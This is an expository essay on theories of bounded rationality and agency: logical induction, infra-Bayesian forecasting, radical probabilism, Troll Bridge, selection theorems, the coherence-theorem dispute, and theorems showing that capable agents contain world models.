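Ordinary probability theory does not allow uncertainty about mathematics. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues give the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, then 1 + 1 = 2 implies it, in the logician's sense of "implies". A statement must be at least as probable as anything that implies it, so a perfect Bayesian would have to be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. Someone who has not calculated the digit would more sensibly give the claim a probability of about 10 per cent.

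Garrabrant and colleagues treat probabilities as prices. Each mathematical statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise, and the reasoner buys and sells shares at a price equal to the probability it assigns to the statement. A slow deductive process outputs theorems one after another. Traders, which are programs that run in polynomial time, buy and sell at the reasoner's prices. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

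Suppose the reasoner prices "this program outputs 0" at $0.70 and "this program outputs 1" at $0.60. A trader can sell one share of each for $1.30 and will owe at most $1, since the two statements cannot both be true. The trader gains at least 30 cents without running the program. If the reasoner kept making the same mistake about other programs, the trader's profits would have no limit, so a logical inductor has to stop making it. It can stop long before it can work out what the programs output.

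Similarly, if the reasoner priced every statement of the form "the $n$th digit of π is a 7" at 0.30, a trader selling one share at a time would gain an average of 20 cents per share. The price must therefore approach 0.10, provided no efficient program can predict the digits better than chance.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable algorithm can meet this standard. They present the standard as a weaker form of the Dutch book argument for probability theory, in which beliefs are irrational if they let a bookmaker take a sure profit from the believer. A logical inductor only has to withstand bookmakers whose strategies are quick to compute.

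### The same method applied to credal sets

Kosoy adapted the market to sets of probability distributions before she and Appel developed infra-Bayesianism. *Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy 2017) studies a forecaster that sees an endless sequence of observations one at a time and keeps predicting the rest. An incomplete model is a convex set of probability distributions over whole sequences, much like the hypotheses of infra-Bayesian learning theory.

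In one of her examples, every second bit in a stream copies the bit before it, while the other bits may follow a rule too complicated for the forecaster to represent. No single distribution available to the forecaster may fit the stream, but the set of all distributions with the copying property does. Her theorem starts from any countable list of incomplete models. It establishes that some forecaster's predictions converge, with probability 1, to every true model on the list:

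$$\lim_{n\to\infty} d_n\bigl(F_n(x_{:n}),\,M_n(x_{:n})\bigr)=0$$

Here $x_{:n}$ is the first $n$ observations, $F_n$ is the forecast made after seeing them, and $M_n$ is the set of distributions that the model then allows. The distance $d_n$ determines how far into the future the forecast has to be reliable. In the example, the forecaster becomes nearly certain that the two bits in each coming pair will match, though it may learn nothing about the first bit of each pair. The theorem holds even if an opponent who sees the forecasts chooses those first bits.

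The proof replaces traders with gamblers, in a market like the one Appel and Kosoy later used to prove regret bounds. Whenever a forecast lies outside a model, some bet is profitable under every distribution in the model, and Kosoy assigns each model gamblers who make such bets. Her forecasts limit how much each gambler can win, so the forecasts cannot keep departing from a true model.

This borrows a method of proof from logical induction but leaves out much of the theory. The forecaster has no deductive process, the gamblers have no time limit, and the theorem covers predictions but not decisions. Kosoy wrote in 2019 that logical induction had helped move her from strict Bayesianism towards incomplete models, but that she did not think logic was the important part. She was also unsure how much the forecasting method mattered, because an agent that has to act can apply the maximin rule directly.

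Forecasting and acting require different amounts of learning. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski describes infra-Bayesian learning as "a one-winner type system", in which the agent only needs to learn the most useful of the true hypotheses. With the two slot machines that pay at least 0.6 and 0.7 on average, for example, an infra-Bayesian agent can settle on the second without checking the claim about the first. A logical inductor eventually learns every applicable pattern that an efficient trader could exploit. Demski left open how much this stronger guarantee about beliefs would improve decisions.

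### Beliefs that change overnight

A Bayesian changes a belief only by updating on something observed. Radical probabilism is the view that beliefs may rationally change without any definite new observation. For example, a mematician might give a conjecture a 60 per cent chance in the evening and 70 per cent the next morning, without being able to name anything she has learned. A strict Bayesian must either call this change irrational or identify an observation that explains it.

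Radical probabilism still rules out some changes in probability. If the mathematician had been at 60 per cent in the evening and expected to be at 70 per cent by morning, she would have expected a trader to profit by buying a share from her at 0.60 and selling it back at 0.70. Her evening probability must therefore equal the average of the probabilities she thinks she may have in the morning. Logical inductors learn to satisfy conditions like this.

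In the comments under his post, Demski suggested that the two theories generalize rationality in independent directions: infra-Bayesianism replaces a single distribution with a set, while radical probabilism relaxes the rule for changing beliefs. He wanted a theory that did both. Kosoy agreed with the aim, but thought an infra-Bayesian agent could achieve it through what she then called Turing reinforcement learning.

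An agent of this type has a computer as well as its usual actions and observations. It can run any program for a limited time and learn from the output, and its hypotheses can describe parts of the world in terms of programs. When Kosoy proposed the idea in 2019, she gave an example of its advantage. Suppose a process in the world behaves like a short program that is too slow to run when the agent needs an answer, and a much longer program gives the same outputs quickly. Learning the longer program directly would take many observations of the world, because complex hypotheses start with little weight. The agent can instead learn the short program from a few observations and use its spare time to discover that the two programs agree.

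The agent then predicts the world better without having seen any more of it. To someone who knew only its beliefs about the world, this would look like a radical update. Kosoy argued that a radical update is equivalent to an ordinary update on secret evidence, and that here the results of computations are the secret evidence. The mathematician might, half-consciously, have checked a special case overnight. If the special case was certain to hold if the conjecture is true, and had a 9/14 chance of holding if it is false, Bayes' rule gives

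$$\frac{0.6}{0.6+0.4\times\frac{9}{14}}=0.7$$

Demski accepted the equivalence but wanted a general account that leaves the hidden source unspecified. The logical induction criterion does this by permitting any change of belief that efficient traders cannot exploit, whatever process produced it. Kosoy asked why an agent should care about such traders if nobody in its environment can make the trades. In her view, standards for beliefs should follow from standards for achieving goals. Demski conceded that this was a weakness. He still counted in the criterion's favor the many attractive properties that follow from ruling out exploitation, and said he would welcome a formal connection to practical success.

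He also asked whether Kosoy's agent could imitate every radical reasoner by running the reasoner as a program and trusting its output. Kosoy was fairly sure it could, but acknowledged that learning with such opaque hypotheses would take a lot of data and computing time. She suggested combining opaque programs with hypotheses whose structure the agent can use. Imitation alone only recasts the reasoner as a hypothesis, so it gives no reason to expect the agent to do well.

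Demski thought a unified theory might take the form of a market with a gap between buying and selling prices. The maximin agent that puts the chance of red between 0.25 and 0.75 would pay at most 25 for a ticket that pays 100 on red, and would want at least 75 to sell one. A logical inductor buys and sells at the same price. In a market with a gap, the width could represent infra-Bayesian caution, while further thought could move both prices. Demski did not know what formalism would achieve this. Kosoy said a theory would convince her if it kept all the good properties of infra-Bayesianism and also allowed more utility functions. Both agreed that logical induction alone was not such a theory.

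### The procrastination paradox

Demski's example of a utility function that infra-Bayesianism should allow comes from the procrastination paradox. An agent wants a button to be pressed at some point and does not care when. If it is sure it will press the button tomorrow, it has no reason to press it today. It can reason the same way the next day, and so it may never press the button.

Demski argued that a logical inductor would avoid this if it always took the action with the highest expected utility conditional on taking it. Let the utility be 1 if the button is ever pressed and 0 otherwise. The inductor learns that pressing today guarantees success, so the expected utility of pressing approaches 1. Now suppose it never presses. Demski expected the inductor to keep some positive probability, say 2 per cent, that the button will never be pressed. The expected utility of waiting would then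 be only about 0.98 in the long run, so the agent would press once the expected utility of pressing rose above that, which contradicts the assumption that it never presses. He acknowledged that if waiting had other benefits, the agent might put off pressing for ever.

This was a sketch, and Kosoy asked for a rigorous theorem. She also doubted that a theory of rationality has to allow such goals. No finite history can show that the button will never be pressed, and she was sceptical of utility functions that depend on an unbounded stretch of time in this way. Discounting would remove the paradox by making the agent press the button at once, but it would also change the goal by making the agent care about when the button is pressed.

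Demski replied that human values may be like this. He thinks of them as the endpoint of a long deliberation, which a computation might approach through endless revision with no way to confirm that it had arrived. Kosoy was more confident in a general theory of rationality than in any detailed claim about human values. If the best theory restricted the possible utility functions, she would first try to describe human values within that restriction.

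### Troll Bridge

A second test case is a problem for logical induction itself. In *Troll Bridge*, which credits its results to Sam Eisenstat, a troll blows up a bridge if an agent crosses it for a dumb reason. The agent gets 10 for crossing safely, 0 for staying put, and −10 if the bridge explodes.

In one version, the agent gives probability 1 to whatever it can prove and 0 to whatever it can refute. It takes the action with the higher expected utility, unless it gives an action probability 0, in which case it takes that action immediately. This exception prevents the agent from rejecting an action merely because it has proved that it will not take it. The troll counts crossing because of this exception as dumb.

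The argument relies on Löb's theorem. If a formal system of the usual kind can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", it can also prove S. Here, S is the statement "if the agent crosses, the bridge blows up".

1. Suppose that S is provable and that the agent crosses.
2. Since its beliefs respect logic, the agent expects −10 from crossing and 0 from staying. It would cross only under the exception.
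3. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, so S is true.
4. This shows that S is true if it is provable, and by Löb's theorem S is provable.

The agent is now certain that crossing would destroy the bridge, so it stays put. It would stay even if the explosion meant a loss of only 0.000001, because it considers that loss certain. Yet the troll would leave the bridge intact for an agent that crossed because it expected to gain.

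A logical inductor that chooses by conditional expected utility and occasionally explores at random can eventually fail. It may cross safely for a long time, gaining 10 each time, until it finds the proof above and stops. *Troll Bridge* states this result but omits its proof.

Demski said that infra-Bayesianism does not respect logic in this sense, and that he saw no obvious way to make it do so. Kosoy asked for a concrete problem in which an infra-Bayesian agent would fail because of this. Demski had none, and did not claim that such agents are defective. He thought they would probably cross the bridge, because they would eventually discard hypotheses that led them to fail, but he worried that their success would not explain what correct reasoning about the bridge looks like. Kosoy suggested studying the problem with an infra-Bayesian version of modal logic, but did not know what would come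 of it.

It is also unclear how to define the problem for an agent that does not reason logically. The troll could punish exploratory crossings, but then the result depends on the agent's initial beliefs. A learner that starts out expecting to gain will cross every time, so the troll never punishes it. For agents that respect logic, the proof holds whatever their initial beliefs.

As a remedy, Demski proposes distinguishing the agent's conditional expectation, which is what it expects on learning that it crosses, from its counterfactual expectation, which is what it thinks crossing would bring about. He argues that a bookmaker can exploit an agent for which the two differ, so they should agree in real situations. But they may differ under the supposition in step 1, where a proof that crossing ends badly lowers the conditional expectation but can leave the counterfactual one high. The agent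 might then cross for a good reason, so step 2 fails. When he wrote *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski had not yet built a theory that worked this way.

### Four gaps in logical induction

By 2023, Kosoy had renamed her agents "metacognitive", because "reinforcement learning" suggests an environment without irreversible mistakes. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, she assumes that running a program seldom does lasting harm, so an agent that survives long enough can learn most facts about computations and use them to plan its riskier actions. No algorithm can compute every fact about what programs output, so this learning problem is nonrealizable, and the agent may need infra-Bayesian hypotheses about mathematics as well as the world.

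She allowed that logical induction might have a place in this framework, but identified four gaps in it:

1. Its guarantees concern beliefs, whereas an agent needs guarantees about how well it will achieve its goals.
2. It has no useful rates of convergence. It also learns from a fixed sequence of theorems, which Kosoy considers hopelessly inefficient. A metacognitive agent should choose which programs to run.
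3. It does not address computational complexity, so it does not lead to feasible algorithms.
4. It does not use what it has learned to improve its own way of learning.

Garrabrant and colleagues had acknowledged much of this in 2016, writing that their algorithm uses its resources inefficiently, makes no decisions and has poor convergence bounds. The traders are limited to polynomial time, but the inductor that has to withstand them can take far longer. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that the theory gives no upper bounds on what a limited reasoner can do and no useful estimates of the computation a task requires.

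Kosoy's framework did not yet fill the gaps either. She described possible starting points, including known methods for learning an automaton, a simple kind of machine, by testing it on chosen inputs and receiving counterexamples to wrong guesses. These methods need only a polynomial number of queries, but she had not yet connected them to planning.

### Agents that test promises

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) extends some of the ideas behind logical induction to decisions. Its agent faces an endless series of decision problems. In each one, the agent picks from a finite list of options, estimates its reward and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. A hypothesis gives a recommended option and a promised reward.

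The theory requires that, in the long run, the agent not overestimate its rewards on average. Also, if a hypothesis keeps predicting higher rewards than the agent's own estimate, the agent may keep rejecting it only if the rewards in tests fall short of those predictions by a total that grows without limit.

The construction is an auction. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the money it has, and the agent follows the winner. The winner pays the promised amount and collects the actual reward. A hypothesis that promises 0.9 and delivers 0.5 loses 0.4 each time it wins and soon cannot afford to win again, though small allowances ensure that the agent never stops testing it altogether. One that promises 0.5 and delivers 0.5 breaks even and can keep bidding.

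In one example, the agent chooses between a known payment and the value of a binary digit far into the expansion of π. If the agent cannot predict the digits, it learns to bet on the digit when the payment is 0.4 and to take the payment when it is 0.6. Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that if the agent can efficiently identify an option that pays at least $L_t$ in round $t$, its long-run average reward is at least the average of $L_t$. Such an agent can run in only slightly more computing time than its hypotheses, but under mild conditions it cannot run in the same amount.

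The payoff guarantee resembles the infra-Bayesian one because both compare the agent's reward with one that some hypothesis correctly guarantees. This comparison matters when the environment can predict the agent. Suppose one option pays 0.5, and another pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option and 0 otherwise. Whatever a deterministic agent chooses, the other option would have paid 0.5 more, so the agent cannot avoid regret in the usual sense. It can still learn to take the guaranteed 0.5. When two of these agents play a prisoner's dilemma, they can learn to cooperate, but the theory guarantees each only its maximin payoff.

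The results are weaker than the infra-Bayesian regret bounds in other respects, because they hold only in the limit and the agent considers only its immediate reward. Oesterheld and colleagues conjecture that their agents could be built using logical inductors with some randomization, and ask whether a stronger version of their criterion would also produce coherent beliefs. Their comparison with related work includes logical induction but not infra-Bayesianism.

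Neither paper embeds one theory in the other. Kosoy's forecaster uses credal sets but does not make decisions, and the decision-making agents in Oesterheld and colleagues' paper do not use credal sets.

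## Selection theorems as a heading for other results about agents

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, proposed searching for selection theorems as a research programme in September 2021 and listed several older results as examples. These results have separate proofs, and Wentworth did not claim to derive them from a common theorem, though he expected somebody eventually would. Researchers have since proved that agents that do well on enough tasks must, in a certain sense, know how their environment works. One recent paper derives several kinds of structure from a single inequality, but each kind needs its own assumption about the tasks.

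### Wentworth's proposal

In programming, a function's type signature specifies what kind of data it takes and what kind it returns. "Add 1" and "multiply by 2" have the same signature, since each takes a number and returns a number. Wentworth wants to find the type signature of an agent, which means working out what kinds of mathematical objects represent its goals and its model of the world, how these parts interact, and how they relate to the physical system that contains them. A selection theorem gives part of the answer for the agents that natural selection, machine learning or economic competition would favour in a broad class of environments.

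*Understanding Selection Theorems*, a summary of the programme, describes a builder with two prototype cleaning robots. Robot A wants polish on a bare floor but wants the polish gone once it has applied it, so it never leaves the room. Robot B ranks the states of the room consistently and moves on when it reaches the best one. A builder who keeps the more useful prototypes will end up with robots like B, even without thinking about how a robot should represent its goals.

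Wentworth hopes that such theorems will help researchers work out what kind of thing human values are, since natural selection produced humans, and recognize agents that form inside trained AI systems. One commenter thought that researchers could choose whatever model of a person suited their purpose. Wentworth replied that a model whose form does not fit the system gives misleading answers. For example, if a parcel will arrive at either 9 a.m. or 5 p.m., a forecast limited to an average and a margin of error will centre on 1 p.m., when the parcel won't come.

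The heading is broad because a selection theorem need not mention selection and may concern only one aspect of an agent, according to LessWrong's *Selection Theorems*, an index page that quotes Wentworth's definition. A proof that some strategy is best can therefore count if we assume that selection would find that strategy. Wentworth noted that even logical induction could count, though he left it off his list.

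He expected that a few fundamental theorems, or perhaps just one, would eventually unify most of the core ideas. The existing theorems seemed to him to point in similar directions, which suggested deeper principles behind them. He added that the programme would be useful even if this unification never happened.

### The results on his list

| Result | Main assumptions | Conclusion about the agent | What selection favours |
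|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence theorems | The agent bets on outcomes, usually with a money-like resource, and has no relevant internal state | It maximizes expected utility under some probabilities | Strategies that no other strategy dominates |
| Kelly criterion | The agent makes a long series of independent bets and can stake up to its whole wealth | It maximizes the expected logarithm of its wealth | Fast long-run growth |
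| Subagents argument | As for coherence theorems, but the agent has internal state that nobody can bet on | It acts like a committee with several utility functions | Strategies that no other strategy dominates |
| Gooder regulator theorem | The agent must summarize its data before it faces a sufficiently varied set of tasks | The best summary is equivalent to a Bayesian probability distribution over the states of the system | Good performance with a small summary |
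| Utility as description length | Somebody has fixed a code for describing outcomes | Maximizing expected utility is the same as minimizing expected description length | Not specified |

One strategy dominates another if it does at least as well in every respect and better in some respect.

The last result in the table is a recasting, and Wentworth calls it a very weak selection theorem. For example, if outcomes have codewords of 1, 2 and 3 bits and utilities of −1, −2 and −3, then minimizing expected code length is the same problem as maximizing expected utility, whether or not an agent is involved. He also discussed Alex Turner's theorems, which show that in environments with certain structures, the best strategies for most goals involve gaining power. He did not count these as selection theorems, but thought they might identify something that works like money in environments that have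 none, which would let coherence theorems apply there.

The Kelly criterion is the result most directly about selection. Suppose a gambler wins an even-money bet with probability 0.6 and can repeat it indefinitely. Staking a fraction $f$ of current wealth each time gives an expected logarithmic growth per bet of

$$0.6\ln(1+f)+0.4\ln(1-f)$$

which is highest at $f=0.2$. A gambler who stakes 20 per cent and wins 60 bets out of 100 finishes with about 7.5 times the original wealth. One who stakes half finishes with about 3 per cent of it, despite having higher expected wealth at every step. As the number of bets grows, the Kelly strategy has the highest growth rate with probability 1.

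Coherence theorems do not single out one utility function. A gambler who values money linearly stakes everything on each favourable bet, and is still an expected utility maximizer. The Kelly criterion does single out one utility function, because it assumes much more about the bets and about which agents survive. If a thousand gamblers stake everything and a thousand follow the Kelly rule for ten even-money bets, each with a 60% chance of winning, about six of the first thousand will probably end with 1,024 times their starting wealth, while a Kelly gambler can end with at most 6.2 times. A process that kept only the richest few would therefore select gamblers who staked everything.

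Some results on the list do have mathematical connections. Wentworth notes that a market of Kelly bettors behaves like a single Bayesian expected utility maximizer. Suppose two bettors have $50 each and put the chance of rain at 0.8 and 0.4. A Kelly bettor divides its wealth between "rain" and "no rain" in proportion to its probabilities, so the market price of a $1 claim on rain is $0.60, the average of the two. If it rains, the bettors end up with $66.67 and $33.33. A Bayesian who had given the two forecasts equal weight would now give them weights of 2/3 and 1/3, which match the bettors' shares of the wealth. This translates one entry on the list into another, but only for markets of this kind.

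### One utility function or several

Wentworth added the subagents argument because of markets in general. Economists have long known that a financial market need not act like a single expected utility maximizer, even though it makes the kind of bets that coherence theorems require and traders compete to remove any sure profit from it. Wentworth attributes this to internal state that the market cannot bet on, such as the distribution of wealth among traders.

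A small firm shows the conflict. It has two owners, each with a veto, so it makes a trade only if neither owner loses and at least one gains. It can hold one of three assets:

| Asset | First owner's utility | Second owner's utility |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 2 |
| A− | 5 | 1 |
| B | 3 | 5 |

The firm will swap A− for A. It won't swap A or A− for B, because the first owner would lose. It won't swap B for A or A− either, because the second owner would lose.

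No single utility function over the three assets can explain these choices. It would have to give A and B equal utility, because the firm won't trade either for the other, and A− and B equal utility for the same reason. A and A− would then have equal utility too, but the firm always trades A− for A. Still, no series of trades can leave the firm worse off, because every trade it accepts helps at least one owner and hurts neither.

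The theorems are consistent because they make different assumptions. The coherence theorem assumes that the agent compares any two assets in the same way whatever it currently holds. The firm's choices depend on what it already holds, which serves as its internal state. Its preferences are also incomplete, since it neither prefers one of A and B to the other nor regards them as equally good. A utility function that depended on the firm's whole trading history could fit its behaviour, but a function of that kind can be found for any behaviour.

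Wentworth proved the subagents result only for trades without uncertainty, and conjectured that it holds more generally. But when trades are uncertain, vetoes can lead to a dominated strategy if the owners can plan ahead. Suppose the firm has an asset worth 4 to each owner, and a fair coin decides which of two trades it will be offered. One would give the owners 7 and 3, and the other 3 and 7. With vetoes, the firm refuses whichever trade it is offered, and each owner keeps 4. If the owners agree beforehand to accept either trade, each expects 5.

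A single agent that maximizes the sum of the two utilities would also accept both trades, since each raises the total from 8 to 10. More generally, if the owners agree on the probabilities and can randomize, every Pareto-optimal plan maximizes some weighted sum of their utilities. The weights may have to change from one problem to the next, like the prior that reproduces a maximin agent's choices. Such a committee is therefore equivalent to an expected utility maximizer within one problem, but not necessarily across many.

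### The dispute over coherence theorems

The philosopher Elliott Thornley argues that there are no coherence theorems. He means that no theorem shows what people writing about AI safety often say such theorems show, which is that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless it can be represented as maximizing expected utility. He goes through the results that they usually cite:

- Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent maximizes expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms: completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. Dominated strategies do not come into it. The same is true of the theorems of Savage and of Bolker and Jeffrey.
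- Dutch book arguments do concern sure losses, but they restrict an agent's degrees of belief and not its preferences. Cox's theorem also concerns only belief.
- The complete class theorem, which grew out of Wald's work, does connect expected utility with avoiding dominated strategies. But it assumes from the start that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

The main dispute is over completeness. Thornley distinguishes indifference from what he calls a preferential gap. A person who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will prefer either one if a dollar is added to it. A person who cannot choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be unable to choose if a dollar is added to the egg. Someone who still cannot choose has a preferential gap, so their preferences are incomplete.

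The standard argument against gaps in preference is a money pump. An agent that prefers A to A−, but has no preference between B and either of them, might swap A for B and then B for A−, and end up worse off. Thornley replies that the agent doesn't have to make both trades. It can follow a policy of never choosing an option that it likes less than one it has already turned down, so after giving up A for B, it refuses A−. He argues that if the agent's strict preferences are transitive, and it can foresee the trades and its own later choices, this policy protects it from every money pump for completeness without requiring it to act against a preference.

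Shah said it was conceptually confused to claim that there are no coherence theorems. He argued that every theorem has assumptions, and offered a small coherence theorem of his own. It concerns an agent that puts a price on every switch from one possible world to another, and never loses money on a series of switches that ends where it began. If the agent would pay $2 to move from the first world to the second and $1 to move from the second to the third, it must demand at least $3 to go back to the first. Thornley accepted the theorem, but pointed out that it only rules out circular preferences and does not show that the agent maximizes expected utility.

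By the end of the exchange, Shah and Thornley agreed about the mathematics. Both accepted that a theorem links expected utility with undominated choice for agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive. Shah granted that no theorem fits Thornley's definition, but he found the definition strange and thought he and others had already made the substantive criticism. In his view, the question is whether an AI system will have preferences over outcomes at all.

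The dispute matters for Wentworth's list because a selection theorem is supposed to derive an agent's type signature. Shah's agent has a price for every switch, so the proof assumes completeness as part of the type signature instead of deriving it. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage have even less to do with selection, since they show only that two descriptions of an agent are equivalent. Using them as selection theorems requires a further argument that selection removes agents that violate the axioms.

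Wentworth had anticipated some of Thornley's criticism. He wrote that selection theorems usually assume part of the type signature and derive another part. He also thought that existing coherence theorems fail to describe people mainly because of their implicit assumptions. The subagents argument on his list concerns agents with incomplete preferences. Thornley's criticism is therefore stronger against the conclusion that advanced AI systems must maximize expected utility than against Wentworth's programme.

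### What an agent must know to cope with change

The gooder regulator theorem is Wentworth's repair of the good regulator theorem, which Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published in 1970. They proved that some optimal regulator is a deterministic function of the system's state, though people often take the theorem to mean that anything that controls a system well must contain a model of that system. The function can be trivial. If the best action is always to do nothing, then doing nothing counts as a model.

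Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove a result closer to the popular reading. Their agent makes one decision based on some observations, and the decision does not affect the environment, as when a doctor makes a diagnosis. A causal model of the environment specifies which variables directly affect which others, and with what probabilities, so it also predicts what happens when somebody intervenes to change one of them.

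The agent's expected utility must come within $\delta$ of the best possible under every local intervention on the environment's variables and every random mixture of these interventions. The agent knows which intervention has occurred. Richens and Everitt show how to use only the agent's choices to reconstruct the causal model of all the variables that affect utility. The reconstruction is exact if the agent is optimal. For small $\delta$, the errors in the probabilities grow in proportion to $\delta$, and some weak causal links may be missing. The theorem covers almost all environments of this kind, apart from finely balanced cases in which a variable has no effect on expected utility.

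The proof works by finding the points at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose an agent that observes nothing is rewarded for correctly guessing whether a patient has a disease. If a mixture of interventions leaves the patient alone with probability $\lambda$ and otherwise cures the disease, the chance of disease is $\lambda p$, where $p$ is the original chance. An optimal agent guesses "disease" only when $\lambda p$ is above one half. If it switches at $\lambda=0.625$, then $p$ must be 0.8.

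Repeating the test after other interventions reveals causes. If the switch is at 0.625 when everyone is forced to smoke and at 0.833 when everyone is forced not to, the chance of disease is 0.8 in the first case and 0.6 in the second. Smoking therefore affects the disease, since the interventions set smoking independently of everything else and a correlation alone could not produce this difference.

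Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to find policies with low regret after any of these changes. Having the model and being able to adapt are therefore equivalent in terms of information. But they assume a lot about the agent, which must respond well to interventions on every variable, including hidden ones. Someone who can describe all these interventions to the agent already knows what the variables are.

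The theorem also excludes agents that act on their environment, as most agents in reinforcement learning do. Richens and Everitt expected that this restriction only simplified the proofs. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper whose title describes an extension to "mediated" tasks, in which the agent's decision affects its utility through the environment.

### What an agent must know to pursue many goals

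*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers agents that act repeatedly and receive different goals in the same environment. The environment is a Markov decision process with finitely many states and no fixed reward. The agent sees the current state and can get from any state to any other. A goal is either a sequence of steps, such as reaching one state and then taking a certain action in another, or a choice between several such sequences. The number of steps is the goal's depth.

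The agent's policy is deterministic. For every goal of depth up to $n$, its chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. Let $P$ be the true probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, and let $\hat P$ be the estimate that Richens and colleagues extract from the policy. They prove that

$$|\hat P-P|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

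If $P$ is 0.5 and the agent is optimal for goals of up to 51 steps, the error is at most 0.1. If the agent has only half the best possible chance of success, the limit rises to about 0.14. Even a mediocre agent must therefore encode an accurate model if it can handle very long goals. Rare events are an exception, because the same optimal agent may be off by 0.02 for a transition with a probability of 0.01, an error twice the true value.

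The method is to offer the agent bets. Suppose it will try to open a stuck door 100 times, and its first move commits it to the goal of succeeding either at most $k$ times or more than $k$ times. If each attempt works with probability 0.7, the likelier goal changes at about $k=70$. We can therefore find the probability by offering this choice for each $k$ and seeing where the agent switches. The agent never has to report a belief, and the method works whatever its internal design.

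The result does not extend to agents that care only about the next step. Richens and colleagues construct an agent that is optimal for all such goals whatever the transition probabilities are, so the probabilities cannot be inferred from its policy. This is one reason the result does not follow from coherence theorems, which typically concern single choices. Another is that Savage's theorem attributes beliefs to an agent without showing that they are true. Some utility function and world model may fit even an agent that acts purely at random and has learned nothing.

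One version does resemble Savage's theorem. If the agent is nearly optimal according to its own model, though not necessarily in the real world, the same procedure recovers that model. Its rationality assumptions are weaker than Savage's, but it takes for granted that the agent has a model.

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their trained agents always failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's bound was useless for them. Even so, the procedure recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which shrank roughly as $1/\sqrt n$ as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

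Richens and colleagues conclude that no one can build a general agent without a world model, even by training methods that never construct one explicitly. This is true in the sense that the agent's policy contains the information a world model would hold. The theorem would also apply to an enormous table listing the right action for every goal and history. They acknowledge that the result does not show that the agent uses a model for planning.

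Neither theorem follows from the other. An agent needs more causal knowledge to cope with changes to its environment than to pursue new goals in a fixed one. If two features of a state always change together, an agent can plan perfectly from the transition probabilities without knowing which feature affects the other. It needs to know this only if somebody might interfere with one of them. But the 2024 theorem does not cover agents whose actions change the environment, so the 2025 theorem does not follow from it.

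Santiago Cifuentes extended the later theorem to random policies and partly observed environments in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026). He also showed that agents with less general abilities already contain enough information to reconstruct the environment.

### Several structures from one inequality

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, comes closest to the kind of unification Wentworth hoped for. He calls his results selection theorems, allows agents to act at random, and requires low regret only on average over a set of tasks. His main arguments all reduce prediction to bets with two options.

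Suppose an event has probability $\tfrac12+m$, and the agent bets against it with probability $w$. Its regret, as a fraction of the best possible chance of winning, is

$$\delta=w\,\frac{4m}{1+2m}$$

If the event has a 0.9 chance and the agent makes the wrong bet a tenth of the time, it wins with probability 0.82 instead of 0.9, a regret of about 9 per cent. If the event has a 0.51 chance, always making the wrong bet gives a regret of less than 4 per cent. Low regret therefore shows that an agent usually bets correctly on events that are far from even, but shows little about how it bets on events that are close to even.

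For fully observed environments, Nayebi uses the same kind of repeated-attempt bets as Richens and colleagues. With one choice of the constants in his theorem, the average error in the recovered transition probabilities is at most

$$\frac{1.73}{\sqrt n}+1.5\,\bar\delta$$

plus a term of order $1/n$, where $\bar\delta$ is the average regret. With 10,000 attempts and an average regret of 1 per cent, this is about 0.032. Unlike the earlier bound, it does not shrink to zero as $n$ grows if the regret stays the same. An average allows the agent to be consistently wrong about a few transitions, and no number of attempts corrects that.

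If choosing an action amounts to an intervention, the recovered probabilities also predict the effects of actions, but they do not determine what would have happened under a different action. For example, a lamp might come on half the time whatever the position of its switch. In one model, a hidden coin toss alone determines whether the lamp is on. In another, both the toss and the switch matter, and flipping the switch always reverses the result. Both models predict the same effects of actions. But if the lamp is on with the switch down, then with the switch up it would still have been on in the first model and off in the second.

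#### Memory and belief

In partly observed environments, an agent may have to remember how it reached its current situation. Engineers have long known that it can act optimally by keeping a belief state, which is a probability for each hidden state given everything the agent has seen, but this does not show that a good agent must have one.

Nayebi tests agents by fixing a sequence of actions and asking for a bet on what they will observe. Suppose a robot can enter two identical-looking corridors. The door at the end opens with probability 0.9 in one and 0.1 in the other. A robot that remembers which corridor it entered can win 90 per cent of its bets. A robot whose memory is the same in both cases wins only half, so its average regret, the shortfall as a share of the best possible win rate, is 44 per cent. Nayebi's memory theorem generalizes this calculation to show that an agent with low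 enough regret cannot have the same memory after both histories in many of the pairs that call for opposite, confident bets.

But an agent makes the same choice whether an event has a probability of 0.6 or 0.9, so these bets do not reveal its complete beliefs. To recover the probability, Nayebi has the agent choose between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning, then varies that chance. With ten evenly spaced lotteries and no regret, the typical error is at most 0.05. If the probabilities also change over time according to linear rules, these choices are enough to recover the rules.

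#### Modularity and matching memories

Nayebi's remaining results depend on further assumptions about the tasks. If the tasks fall into separate blocks, low regret requires the agent to keep the distinctions that matter in each block, which he calls informational modularity. The agent does not need separate modules, because a single memory that mixed information from all the blocks would also meet this requirement if it preserved every distinction.

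If the correct bet depends on a hidden regime, such as whether food is scarce, the agent's memory must track the regime. Nayebi compares such variables to emotions, which influence behaviour across many tasks, but he makes no claim about feelings. If two agents perform nearly perfectly on the same tests and remember nothing beyond what the tests require, their memories must be the same except for how their states are labelled. The second condition is needed because an agent that also remembers irrelevant details will have a different memory.

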